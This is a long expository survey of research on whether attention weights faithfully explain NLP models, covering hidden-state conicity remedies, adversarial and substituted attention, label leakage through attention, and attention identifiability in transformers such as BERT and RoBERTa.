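The Diabetes dataset illustrates the problem with real data. Its conicity is 0.61, higher than on SNLI or any of the bAbI tasks, yet F1 fell to zero every time Tutek and Šnajder altered their models' attention weights. Like Jain and Wallace, they attribute this sensitivity to a very small number of words that strongly indicate diabetes. A few hidden states that differ from the rest barely affect an average over nearly 2,000, but the prediction may depend on them.

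### Making hidden states less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues built two versions of the LSTM with lower conicity. The Orthogonal LSTM changes how the network computes each hidden state. It first produces an ordinary hidden state ĥₜ, then removes the part that points in the same direction as the sum s of all earlier ones:

hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ·s) / (s·s)] s

This condition is weaker than requiring all hidden states to be perpendicular to one another, which is impossible when a text has more words than a hidden state has dimensions. The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary LSTM equations but adds λ times the conicity to the training loss. The researchers set λ to 0.5 for most datasets.

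The table gives conicity, with percentage accuracy in brackets. The last two columns give the conicity of random directions and the accuracy of a word-by-word MLP encoder with attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Random conicity | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 (81.79) | 0.20 (79.95) | 0.28 (80.05) | 0.25 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 0.69 (89.49) | 0.08 (88.54) | 0.18 (88.71) | 0.08 | 88.29 |
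| Diabetes | 0.61 (92.31) | 0.08 (91.99) | 0.12 (87.05) | 0.02 | 85.39 |
| ADR Tweets | 0.77 (87.02) | 0.24 (87.04) | 0.27 (83.20) | 0.24 | 80.60 |
| SNLI | 0.56 (78.23) | 0.12 (76.96) | 0.27 (76.46) | 0.27 | 75.35 |
| Quora (whether two questions are paraphrases) | 0.59 (78.74) | 0.04 (78.40) | 0.33 (78.61) | 0.30 | 77.78 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.56 (99.10) | 0.07 (100.00) | 0.22 (99.90) | 0.19 | 42.00 |
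| bAbI, two facts | 0.48 (40.10) | 0.05 (40.20) | 0.21 (56.10) | 0.12 | 33.20 |
| CNN | 0.45 (63.07) | 0.06 (58.19) | 0.07 (54.30) | 0.04 | 37.40 |

Conicity fell a great deal, while accuracy usually fell only slightly. But even that small drop eliminated the LSTM's entire advantage over the MLP on SST, and most of it on IMDB. Accuracy fell most on CNN, by 4.9 points for the Diversity LSTM and 8.8 for the Orthogonal LSTM.

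Shuffling the attention weights substantially changed the output of both modified LSTMs, but on several datasets it had little effect on the ordinary LSTM. Like Serrano and Smith, Mohankumar and colleagues also removed hidden states in order of attention weight until the decision changed. The modified models usually changed their decisions after far fewer removals than the ordinary LSTM. Mohankumar and colleagues take both results as evidence that attention is more faithful in the modified models.

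The shuffling result follows partly from the training objective. If the hidden states have similar lengths, low conicity means that their plain average is close to zero. The attention-weighted sum, averaged over all shuffles, is then also close to zero, where the model is undecided. Shuffling the weights of a confident model will therefore usually remove much of its confidence, regardless of which words had the largest weights. On several datasets, the Diversity LSTM reached a conicity well below that of random directions, such as 0.04 against 0.30 on Quora.

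A comparison with rationales is better evidence. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to select a rationale, a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict almost as accurately as from the full text. The total attention weight on those words rose from 0.35 in the ordinary LSTM to 0.62 in the Diversity LSTM on SST, and from 0.47 to 0.76 on IMDB, even though the Diversity LSTM's rationales were shorter. The conicity penalty does not guarantee this result, because it does not depend on which words are sufficient for a prediction.

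The Diversity LSTM's weights also look more sensible. On Yelp, where punctuation makes up 11 per cent of the tokens, the ordinary LSTM gave it 28.6 per cent of its attention and the Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1 per cent. Fifteen in-house computer science graduates compared the two models' heatmaps on 200 examples from each of four datasets, with three judges per example. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap in 72.3 per cent of cases on Yelp, 62.2 per cent on SNLI, 88.4 per cent on Quora and 99.0 per cent on the simplest bAbI task. These preferences measure how plausible the weights look to people, not how faithfully they reflect the way the model makes its predictions.

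### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Tutek and Šnajder approached the problem from the words. A classifier has no incentive to preserve each word's identity in its hidden state, so they tried several ways of forcing a BiLSTM to do so:

- Concatenation joins each word's embedding to its hidden state. A variant adds the two instead, with similar results.
- A tying penalty adds (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖² to the training objective, where eₜ is the embedding and δ sets the strength. It pulls each hidden state towards its own word.
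- Masked-word prediction gives the encoder a second task, in which it has to name words hidden at random from the rest of the text.

The table gives each model's average F1 score, in per cent, over five training runs with additive attention. The numbers in brackets are the changes in score when shuffled and uniform weights, respectively, replace the attention weights at test time.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
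|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0 / −2.8) | 83.7 (−4.7 / −1.9) | 83.5 (−18.0 / −7.0) | 82.8 (−15.6 / −5.9) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9 / −2.3) | 95.9 (−2.6 / −1.5) | 95.0 (−14.6 / −3.3) | 95.2 (−6.6 / −1.5) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1 / −9.8) | 91.3 (−28.2 / −25.0) | 91.4 (−43.2 / −39.7) | 91.5 (−66.0 / −76.3) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4 / −10.0) | 88.3 (−14.0 / −10.2) | 87.1 (−43.3 / −56.2) | 87.5 (−26.5 / −22.8) |
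| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4 / −21.6) | 92.8 (−22.2 / −19.3) | 91.3 (−27.6 / −31.4) | 89.7 (−37.7 / −35.0) |

Tying makes the predictions much more sensitive to the weights and lowers F1 by about one point or less. Concatenation makes a clear difference only on 20 Newsgroups, probably because the final layer can ignore the added embedding and continue to use the mixed part of the hidden state. The scoring function matters too. With dot-product attention, the unmodified model already lost 36.8 points on 20 Newsgroups when its weights were shuffled, and tying increased the drop only to 42.8.

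The largest losses overstate how much information the weights carried. With dot-product attention and tying, uniform weights lowered F1 on Anemia from 91.0 to zero, which is worse than labeling every case positive. The threshold probably no longer suited the averages produced by uniform weights, as in the invented film-review example.

Tutek and Šnajder also passed each hidden state through the final layer on its own, which gives the prediction the model would make if that position had all the weight. How much these predictions differ determines how much changing the weights can alter the output. In one SST sentence, nearly every word in the unmodified model gave about the same probability as the whole sentence. With tying, neutral words moved towards 0.5 and only a few words could produce a confident prediction alone. The average probability per word fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from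 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News. This is more direct evidence than conicity because it measures the hidden states in the direction the classifier uses.

In a preliminary experiment, the unmodified models became less sensitive to shuffling as their encoders got deeper. On IMDB, the loss from shuffling fell from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, while F1 stayed at about 88. More mixing between words or flatter attention weights could explain this.

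To check whether the hidden states kept more information about their own words, they estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states. For frequent words on SST, the estimate rose from 2.3 to 4.9 with tying and to 3.7 with masked-word prediction. But a hidden state can identify its own word and still contain information about others. Masked-word prediction even encourages this, since the encoder can predict a missing word only from its neighbours.

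*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) later used the conicity penalty and tying to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. It used these instead of the Orthogonal LSTM and masked-word prediction because they had proved more efficient and stable.

### Does the remedy explain the original model?

Bastings and Filippova list both sets of experiments among attempts to "improve" attention weights. The word fits because training with a penalty produces a new model with different parameters. On Yelp, the Diversity LSTM is almost as accurate as the ordinary LSTM (95.4 against 95.6 per cent) but gives punctuation about a ninth as much attention. Its heatmap would therefore misrepresent where the ordinary LSTM puts its weight.

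If retraining a model to make its hidden states more distinct also makes its prediction more sensitive to the attention weights, then the similarity of the hidden states was probably part of the reason the original model was insensitive. Retraining also changes the attention weights and the final layer, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if only the hidden states had changed.

Someone free to choose the model may prefer the modified one, even if it is slightly less accurate. But if the tying penalty were strong enough to make every hidden state equal to its word's embedding, the encoder would ignore context and could no longer capture the negation in "not dull". Tutek and Šnajder say that their methods are not foolproof and call for tests on datasets where people have marked the relevant words, though such marks would test only plausibility.

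For a model already in use, a researcher can compute θ·hₜ at every position and compare the highest and lowest values. If they are close, redistributing the attention weights could not have changed the prediction much, so the heatmap cannot explain it. This check requires no retraining and applies to the model whose prediction needs explaining.

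## Do attention weights carry information when the encoder is taken away?

If attention weights refer to words, they should still be useful to a model that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by moving the weights into a simpler classifier. They trained the standard BiLSTM model and recorded its weights αₜ for every text. Then they trained a word-by-word MLP on the same texts, with the recorded weights fixed in both training and testing:

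ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ tanh(Wxₜ + b))

Here xₜ is the vector of word t, and the MLP learns only W, b and θ. The MLP never combines a word with its neighbours, so information about context can reach it only through the attention weights.

They compared the BiLSTM's weights with uniform weights and with weights that the MLP learned. A fourth set came from an adversary, a second BiLSTM trained to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. The table gives F1 on the positive class.

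| Weights in the MLP | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the MLP did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with its own, and better with its own than with uniform weights. On IMDB, the MLP with the BiLSTM's weights did as well as the full BiLSTM model. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights are not arbitrary and "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". In their conference talk, one of their requirements for faithful attention is that the weights be useful without context.

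The advantage over the MLP's own weights amounts to about 34 fewer errors on Diabetes, 18 on Anemia, 74 on IMDB and 12 on SST. The results table gives one score per cell, without the variation between seeds, so the SST result is weak evidence.

Without the encoder, the adversary's weights mostly led to poor predictions. On SST they gave an F1 of 0.592, lower than the 0.67 from calling every sentence positive. The exception was Anemia, where they did as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that positive records contain a few telling words that are hard for an adversary to avoid, so its weights stayed closer to the originals. The average JSD was about 0.58 on Anemia and above 0.61 on the other datasets.

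That difference is small compared with F1 scores of 0.932 on Anemia and 0.700 on IMDB, and a JSD of 0.58 is 83 per cent of the maximum. Perhaps a record of about 2,200 words contains other words that distinguish the two kinds of anemia equally well, and the adversary's attention weights fall on those. In that case, two very different heatmaps would both mark informative words.

### What the weights may carry besides importance

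The BiLSTM computed its weights after processing the whole text, so they may encode its prediction. Suppose it puts nearly all its weight on "the" in positive reviews and on "of" in negative ones. Almost every review contains both words, and neither expresses an opinion. The MLP would learn to associate "the" with positive reviews and "of" with negative ones. It would classify reviews about as well as the BiLSTM does, but its high F1 would not show which words matter.

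A less extreme case is harder to judge. A review might contain both "great" and "dull", and the BiLSTM uses context to identify the verdict as negative and puts its weight on "dull". The MLP then gets the right answer from a relevant word, but it could not have selected that word by itself, so part of its score reflects the BiLSTM's use of context.

Such leakage isn't automatic. The adversary's encoder also read the whole text, yet its weights were nearly useless to the MLP on SST.

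The weights that the MLP learned itself give a rough idea of how much leakage could matter. Each of its attention scores depends on one word, and context affects the weights only when the softmax rescales the scores. These weights account for 0.295 of the 0.349 gain that the BiLSTM's weights give over uniform weights on Diabetes, and 0.025 of the 0.042 gain on IMDB. The rest of the gain may come from context or leaked labels, or may arise because an MLP with fixed weights has less to learn.

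### Combinatorial shortcuts

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this kind of leakage a combinatorial shortcut: the layers after attention use information in the weights themselves as well as the content of the highlighted words. In their extreme example, attention highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, so the classifier only has to check which end is highlighted.

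They compare attention to an experiment without random assignment. Uranium miners may live as long as other people because mostly strong people become miners, so a careless comparison would make mining look harmless. Similarly, in ordinary training the attention layer sets the weights for each text, so a word may seem to indicate a positive review only because the layer gives it a high weight in positive reviews. To measure what a highlighted word indicates about the label, researchers would have to give a classifier random combinations of texts and weights.

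To show that shortcuts occur, Bai and colleagues added four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every IMDB review. They restricted attention to these tokens and the first five words, but computed the weights from a query that encoded the whole review. They followed attention with either a plain sum or a recurrent convolutional network (RCNN), which is sensitive to word order. The table shows the average share of attention on the added tokens over ten runs, measured on the training data.

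| Layer after attention | Reviews | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Sum | negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| RCNN | positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| RCNN | negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

The tokens are the same in every review, so the information about sentiment is in how the model weights them. With a plain sum, weight on A almost always meant a positive review. Bai and colleagues suggest that A took this role in run after run because its fixed word vector is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors of the other three tokens are closer to "bad".

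The design strongly encourages the shortcut, because a review's first five words rarely reveal the reviewer's opinion, and the rest of the review can reach the classifier only through the attention weights. The experiment therefore shows that training produces such a code when it helps classification. It does not show how common these codes are in the standard classifier, where every hidden state is available.

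Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. Random attention pretraining first trains the later layers with random weights, then freezes them and trains only the attention layer. The other remedy gives each training example with label y and attention weights m an importance of

w = P(y) / P(y|m)

in the loss. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 95 per cent of the reviews with a certain pattern of weights are. Positive reviews with that pattern then count 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 each and negative ones 0.5/0.05 = 10 each. The two groups now have equal total influence, so the pattern alone no longer predicts the label. This fails if a pattern occurs with one label only, because there are no opposite examples to count more heavily. It also requires a good estimate of P(y|m), which keeps changing as the attention layer learns, and it assumes that the text influences which weights appear only through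 its label.

With this reweighting, the plain-sum model gave the added tokens 6.5 per cent of its attention in positive reviews and 6.7 per cent in negative ones. The RCNN still gave them 20.5 and 20.8 per cent, which is slightly more than before for positive reviews. But the large difference between the classes, which the shortcut depends on, disappeared. Random pretraining left more of this difference, with 6.9 and 20.6 per cent for the plain sum.

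A second experiment used L2X, a method that trains a network to select a few words that explain another model's prediction. Bai and colleagues selected ten words from each IMDB review and found that the model being explained made the same prediction from those words alone for 89.2 per cent of reviews. When they also gave the selector the model's prediction as input, the figure dropped to 48.8 per cent, and the selected words were often "and" or rare words outside the vocabulary. Random pretraining raised the figure to 97.1 per cent, and reweighting raised it to 94.3 per cent.

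The drop is good evidence of a private code, because the extra information should have made selection easier. The recovery is harder to interpret, because a selector with access to the answer can pick "dull" over "great" to support that answer, and neither remedy prevents this.

### Separating word importance from leaked labels

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a criterion for leakage in methods that show a predictor only some of the input. A method avoids leakage if and only if the probability of a selection depends solely on the values selected. In their example, two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector shows only the first feature when both are 1, only the second when exactly one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. A predictor that knows this rule is always right, even though it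 never receives both features. If it receives only a first feature of 1, it can answer 2, although that value alone leaves 1 and 2 equally likely.

The criterion would exclude almost everything if it were applied to attention. A BiLSTM's attention weights depend on every word, and so do the MLP's, because the softmax divides by a sum over all positions. Oosterhuis and colleagues point out that ordinary normalisation violates their condition.

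A more practical control prevents the predictor from learning the code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a selector and a predictor together lets the selector encode predictions in its choices. Their test, EVAL-X, can detect this encoding using a predictor that can handle any subset of the input.

The problem is still current, and *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) illustrates it with ice cream sales that occur only at 25°C or above. A selector can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day. The predictor then learns that zero means sales, so temperature seems unimportant on those days. The paper's method replaces hidden values with random draws from each feature's distribution, so that a zero no longer serves as a signal. The experiments show no leakage, although a network could in principle learn to recognise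 unnatural combinations of values.

A similar control for the MLP diagnostic would be to train the MLP with random attention weights, including some concentrated on a few words, then freeze it and supply the BiLSTM's weights only at test time. The MLP would have learned that "the" and "of" are uninformative, so weights that encoded the label through those words would not help it. If the BiLSTM's weights still beat uniform and random ones, they must favour words that are themselves evidence for the label.

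This control would not detect the choice of "dull" over "great". A second control could give each word in the vocabulary its average BiLSTM weight over the training texts, relative to 1/T, and rescale these averages within each test text. Such weights cannot depend on how the BiLSTM classified a particular review. If the MLP did as well with them as with the original BiLSTM weights, general word importance would be enough to explain its score. Any shortfall would show how much of the score came from context or leakage. Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic includes neither control.

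### Eight seeds and a trained adversary

To find out how much attention weights vary between ordinary models, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. For each text, they measured the largest JSD from the base model's weights. The weights were stable on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights for these patients. Perhaps no word clearly indicates the absence of diabetes, in which case training would do little to favor one position over another.

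They then replaced the search over individual texts with a single adversarial model for the whole dataset. With a for the adversary and b for the base model, its loss on each text is

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where KL(αₐ ‖ α_b) = Σₜ αₐₜ ln(αₐₜ/α_bₜ). The first term penalises different predictions. The second rewards different weights, especially weight on positions that the base model almost ignored, and λ sets the size of the reward. One set of parameters has to produce all the weights, so the adversary has much less freedom than a search that starts afresh for every text.

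Each cell of the table gives F1, the average TVD between predictions and the average JSD between weights.

| Dataset | No reward for different weights (λ = 0) | Best F1 with JSD above 0.4 | Large reward (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.779 / 0.012 / 0.098 | 0.775 / 0.015 / 0.409 | 0.643 / 0.069 / 0.693 |
| Anemia | 0.936 / 0.008 / 0.056 | 0.942 / 0.017 / 0.481 | 0.872 / 0.086 / 0.693 |
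| IMDB | 0.906 / 0.011 / 0.043 | 0.906 / 0.014 / 0.405 | 0.885 / 0.039 / 0.691 |
| SST | 0.816 / 0.032 / 0.075 | 0.823 / 0.036 / 0.514 | 0.821 / 0.036 / 0.624 |

A model can thus have clearly different attention weights without losing any F1. But F1 drops when the weights hardly overlap with the originals. It falls below the uniform baseline on Diabetes and Anemia, and on IMDB it loses 0.017 of the 0.023 that attention had added to the BiLSTM.

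Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results mostly support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they think Jain and Wallace's search greatly exaggerates how easy it is. In one IMDB review, the search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary left several words with more than 0.1 each. The diabetes dataset was again an exception, since even moderate changes to the attention weights affected the predictions.

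However, the adversary has its own encoder, and Wen and colleagues found that the informative hidden states move along with the weights in such models. The original and adversarial heatmaps may therefore each be faithful to their own model. Concluding that neither explains anything requires the assumption, listed by Jacovi and Goldberg, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning process.

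The adversary's weights gave an F1 of only 0.700 in the MLP but 0.905 with the adversary's own encoder. Evidently they fell on hidden states that were informative even though the words at those positions were not. The MLP diagnostic can detect this, so it is a useful test of whether weights indicate informative words, but it is a poor test of whether they are faithful to a model that has an encoder.

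Even if each heatmap is faithful to its own model, a developer can influence which heatmap users see. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models on gender-biased data and penalized attention to words such as pronouns. The models still relied on those words, but their heatmaps no longer showed this, which misled people into thinking the models were unbiased.

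### Why the adversary moves freely on SST

On SST, raising λ, the reward for different attention weights, from 0.001 to 1 leaves the JSD between the weights at about 0.62 to 0.65 and the TVD between the predictions at 0.036 to 0.061. An imitator trained without that reward already has a TVD of 0.032, so much of the disagreement in predictions comes from retraining on a small dataset, and moving most of the attention elsewhere adds very little.

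This is expected where a plain average of the hidden states is nearly enough. A typical hidden state on SST responds to most of the sentence. If the sentiment is available at almost every position, a weighted average will contain it however the weights are distributed, and the adversary can train its encoder to strengthen it where needed. Uniform weights lie below the adversary's curve, which means that a model using them matches the base model's predictions more closely than an adversary whose weights differ from the base model's by the same amount.

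The attention weights can move freely on SST because of the dataset and the encoder, so this result doesn't predict what an adversary could do on a task that requires selection.

### Does changing the weights test a model that nobody trained?

Ju and colleagues, quoted by Bibal and colleagues, share Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to substituted weights. They say the manipulation is meaningless because a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

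As the objection says, the attention layer would never produce the substituted weights for that text. But a reader of a heatmap may conclude that the prediction depended on a word getting its weight, which is a claim about what would have happened with different weights. Testing that claim requires weights other than the ones the layer produced. The final layer also gives a definite output for any weights, and that output reflects the trained parameters.

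The objection applies mainly to large effects, since the final layer may have failed because it received an average unlike those it was trained on. That explanation is much less likely when the prediction barely changes. So the objection is a bigger problem for the evidence that Vashishth and colleagues drew from large losses at test time than for the small changes Jain and Wallace found.

Retraining avoids the mismatch but replaces the model whose prediction needed explaining, so neither method preserves both the original model and its normal relationship between text and attention weights.

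### Can anyone isolate the effect of attention?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, reject all causal explanations based on attention. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must describe what would have happened if things had been different. Establishing this requires a surgical intervention, which changes one factor and holds the other relevant factors constant. For example, if A influences C both directly and through B, testing the direct influence requires keeping B fixed.

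Grimsley and colleagues argue that experiments on attention cannot meet this standard, because attention is the last part of a long computation, the earlier layers also affect the outcome, and the experimenters hold only some of the variables constant. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour, and they recommend non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

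This conclusion is too strong for the standard classifier. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the final layer and every hidden state fixed. The earlier layers affect the prediction only through the hidden states and the attention weights, so once both are set, nothing else upstream can interfere. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* also treats varying one component while controlling the rest as the way to find out what that component causes, and bases its interchange interventions on this method.

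Attention weights must sum to one, so raising the weight on "waste" means lowering at least one other weight. An experiment can therefore only measure the effect of moving weight from some positions to others.

The objection is stronger when the supposed cause is a word, because changing a word also alters its neighbours' hidden states and all the attention weights. Leave-one-out scores measure the total effect of removing a word, which can't be attributed to that word's attention weight.

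## Do the same problems arise in transformers and large language models?

In the standard classifier, attention comes after the encoder, so a researcher can change the attention weights without changing any hidden state. In a transformer, attention is part of the encoder. Each layer applies it to the hidden states from the layer below, so changing the weights in one layer can also change the hidden states in the layers above.

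In this arrangement, called self-attention, each position i has its own attention weights Aᵢ₁, …, Aᵢₙ over the positions of the text. In language models that generate text, they cover only the positions up to i. A layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, side by side and adds their results to the hidden state xᵢ:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σ_heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here f is a linear transformation that each head learns. The first term, xᵢ, is the residual connection, which carries the hidden state around the attention unchanged. An MLP then processes each position separately, with its own residual connection.

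BERT-base, a widely used pre-trained transformer, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A text of 128 tokens therefore has 12 × 12 × 128 = 18,432 sets of attention weights, compared with one in the standard classifier. A test that changes the weights in one layer also changes the hidden states that later layers' weights are applied to.

### Is there a neutral setting for the weights?

To find out whether a model needs attention, a researcher has to replace the learned weights with something neutral. Zero usually isn't neutral, as Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026) explain in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*. They detect when people switch tasks from head and eye movements, and use integrated gradients to measure how much each attention weight affected the result. This method raises the weights gradually from a reference value to their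 actual values and adds up the effect on the output F. If the reference is zero, the scores for a head with attention matrix A add up to F(A) − F(0), so their meaning depends on F(0).

Suppose a model's output is the sum of 2 from the residual connection, 1 from one head and 3 from another. Setting the first head to zero gives an output of 5, and setting the second to zero gives 3, so the two heads have different reference points. Setting both to zero still leaves 2, which varies with the text because the residual connection carries the text's content.

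Ouyang and colleagues solved this by building a model with one head and no residual connection around the attention, so that setting all the attention weights to zero gives the same output for every input. Their solution depends on this special design and cannot supply a neutral reference for an ordinary transformer. Softmax also never produces all-zero weights, since its weights must add up to one.

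Uniform weights add up to one, but they mix the positions as much as possible. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, compared attention in which each position attends only to itself with attention spread evenly over all positions so far. In principle, the residual connection and the head's transformation f can counteract the mixing. In most heads of the four language models studied, including LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, they did not counteract it, and the hidden states became more alike as attention became more uniform.

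Redistributing attention weights has little effect when the hidden states they cover are alike. Uniform weights in a lower layer could make the hidden states above it more alike, and so make the weights in higher layers look unimportant. A baseline meant to show whether the model needs attention would then worsen the other confounder, the encoder's effect on the weights.

### Shuffled weights and constant weights

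Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of transformers at test time, first in one layer and then cumulatively in more. They used BERT, fine-tuned on single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks, and a standard transformer for English-to-German translation. Unlike in their recurrent models, shuffling substantially lowered performance on all three kinds of task. In translation, the largest effects came from the first step of the decoder and from the attention connecting the decoder to the encoder. Shuffling there almost stops information from the source sentence reaching the decoder.

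Vashishth and colleagues explain the result for single texts by saying that self-attention is not a gate, because each weight depends on two positions. A simpler explanation is that shuffling the weights sends information to the wrong positions and so damages the encoder, as uniform weights did in DistilBERT. They did not retrain these transformers with altered weights, so the losses in performance don't show that sentiment classification needs learned attention.

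Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, made a less drastic replacement. They averaged each head's attention matrices over many texts and used this average for every input, so the head still mixes positions, but always in the same proportions. They froze the rest of the pre-trained model and trained a small classifier on its hidden states, so only the classifier could adapt. The experiment therefore lies between test-time and retrained substitution.

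One study tested six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six tasks. Replacing every attention matrix lowered scores by a relative 8 per cent on average, and replacing half of them usually made no major difference. Models that scored higher to begin with lost more.

For RoBERTa-base, they compared the average with other constant matrices. One gives most weight to each position itself and less to more distant positions, another lets each position attend only to itself, and the last removes the heads entirely.

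| Task | Learned weights | Average weights | Weights by distance | Own position only | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
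| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The second and fourth columns of scores separate two uses of attention. Changing from "own position only" to average weights adds mixing across positions in fixed proportions, and changing from average to learned weights lets those proportions depend on the text. For finding names, the first change adds 34 points and the second only 3. For inference, the gains are 6 and 9 points, so adapting to the text matters more. However, the frozen layers were trained with mixing, so part of the first gain may reflect how poorly they work without it.

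The average loss of 8 per cent also makes attention look less useful than it is, because it is a share of the raw score, and a model can score well above zero by always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, that gives about 0.35. RoBERTa-base scores 0.43 more than this and loses 0.09 with average weights, which is 21 per cent of the improvement but 12 per cent of the raw score. Hassid and colleagues note that on MRPC, some of the models with constant weights score close to what always choosing the most common label would give.

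Average weights work as well as they do because many heads have attention patterns that change little from text to text. In about 90 per cent of the average matrices, positions attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40 per cent of the heads put most of their weight on special tokens that mark the start of the text or separate its parts. Matrices averaged over MultiNLI texts worked almost as well on the other tasks as matrices averaged over those tasks' own texts.

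Performance fell more when the models had to predict hidden words, the task used in pre-training. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models are specialised for that task, not because the task needs attention more. They cite ELECTRA, which has a different pre-training task and whose log perplexity worsened by only 0.44, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the others. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting hidden words from the start, so its performance had less room to fall, and the comparison does not settle which explanation is right.

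This experiment tests the need for text-dependent weights much better than shuffling does, but it does not control for mixing, because the constant matrices still mix words. If a head works equally well with its average weights, its heatmap for a particular review mostly shows where the head attends regardless of the text. The heatmap may describe the computation correctly without explaining why this review received a different label from another.

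### Different weights with exactly the same output

A long text leaves room for many sets of attention weights that give a head's exact output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves this by counting dimensions. Suppose a text has 128 positions and a head works with 64 numbers per position. Changing the weights of one position by δ₁, …, δ₁₂₈ has no effect on the head's output if

Σⱼ δⱼ f(xⱼ) = 0

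The vectors f(xⱼ) span at most 64 dimensions, so keeping the output fixed imposes at most 64 independent equations on the 128 weights. The weights can therefore change in at least 64 independent directions without changing the output. If they must still add up to one, at least 63 directions remain. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these remaining directions gives another valid set of weights.

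Suppose there are three positions and f(xⱼ) is a single number at each: 4, 2 and 0. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. The middle position has the highest weight in the first set and the lowest in the other, yet every later layer receives the same input.

The paper proposes effective attention, which projects the weights onto the directions that affect the output and removes the rest. In the example, both sets of weights become (0.4, 0.2, 0). The third weight becomes 0, however large it was, because the vector at that position is zero.

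In BERT, raw attention to the separator token has a large peak in the middle layers that effective attention lacks. The two were identical below 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer, so the problem barely affects a 19-word SST sentence. For an average IMDB review of 179 tokens, there would be at least 114 dimensions in which the weights could change without changing the output, even if they had to add up to one.

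We can't tell from the number of dimensions how far the weights can move. If a weight is almost zero, the weights can move only slightly in any direction that lowers it before it reaches zero. The model also may not have been able to produce the alternative weights, so *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head must be able to obtain them from its own calculation of attention scores. Unlike ordinary attention weights, the values of effective attention can be negative and need not add up to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, whose values do form a probability distribution.

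These corrections determine which hidden states affected a head's output, but none of them deals with the mixing of information from other words into those hidden states.

### How much of a word remains at its position

The same study of BERT measured this mixing by taking gradients of each hidden state with respect to every input token and calculating each token's share of the total. The token at the hidden state's own position had a median share of 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last.

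Even so, the position's own token remained the largest single contributor for about 70 per cent of positions in the last two layers. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so each token would contribute under 2 per cent if all contributed equally. A learned linear transformation recovered the correct input token from 93 per cent of the last layer's hidden states.

Identifying the word at a position does not show what information an attention head obtains from that position. If a head in the last layer puts its weight on "film", a researcher can probably tell from the hidden state there that the word was "film". But the hidden state is more sensitive to the other words combined than to "film", so the head may be using information that earlier layers collected from those words.

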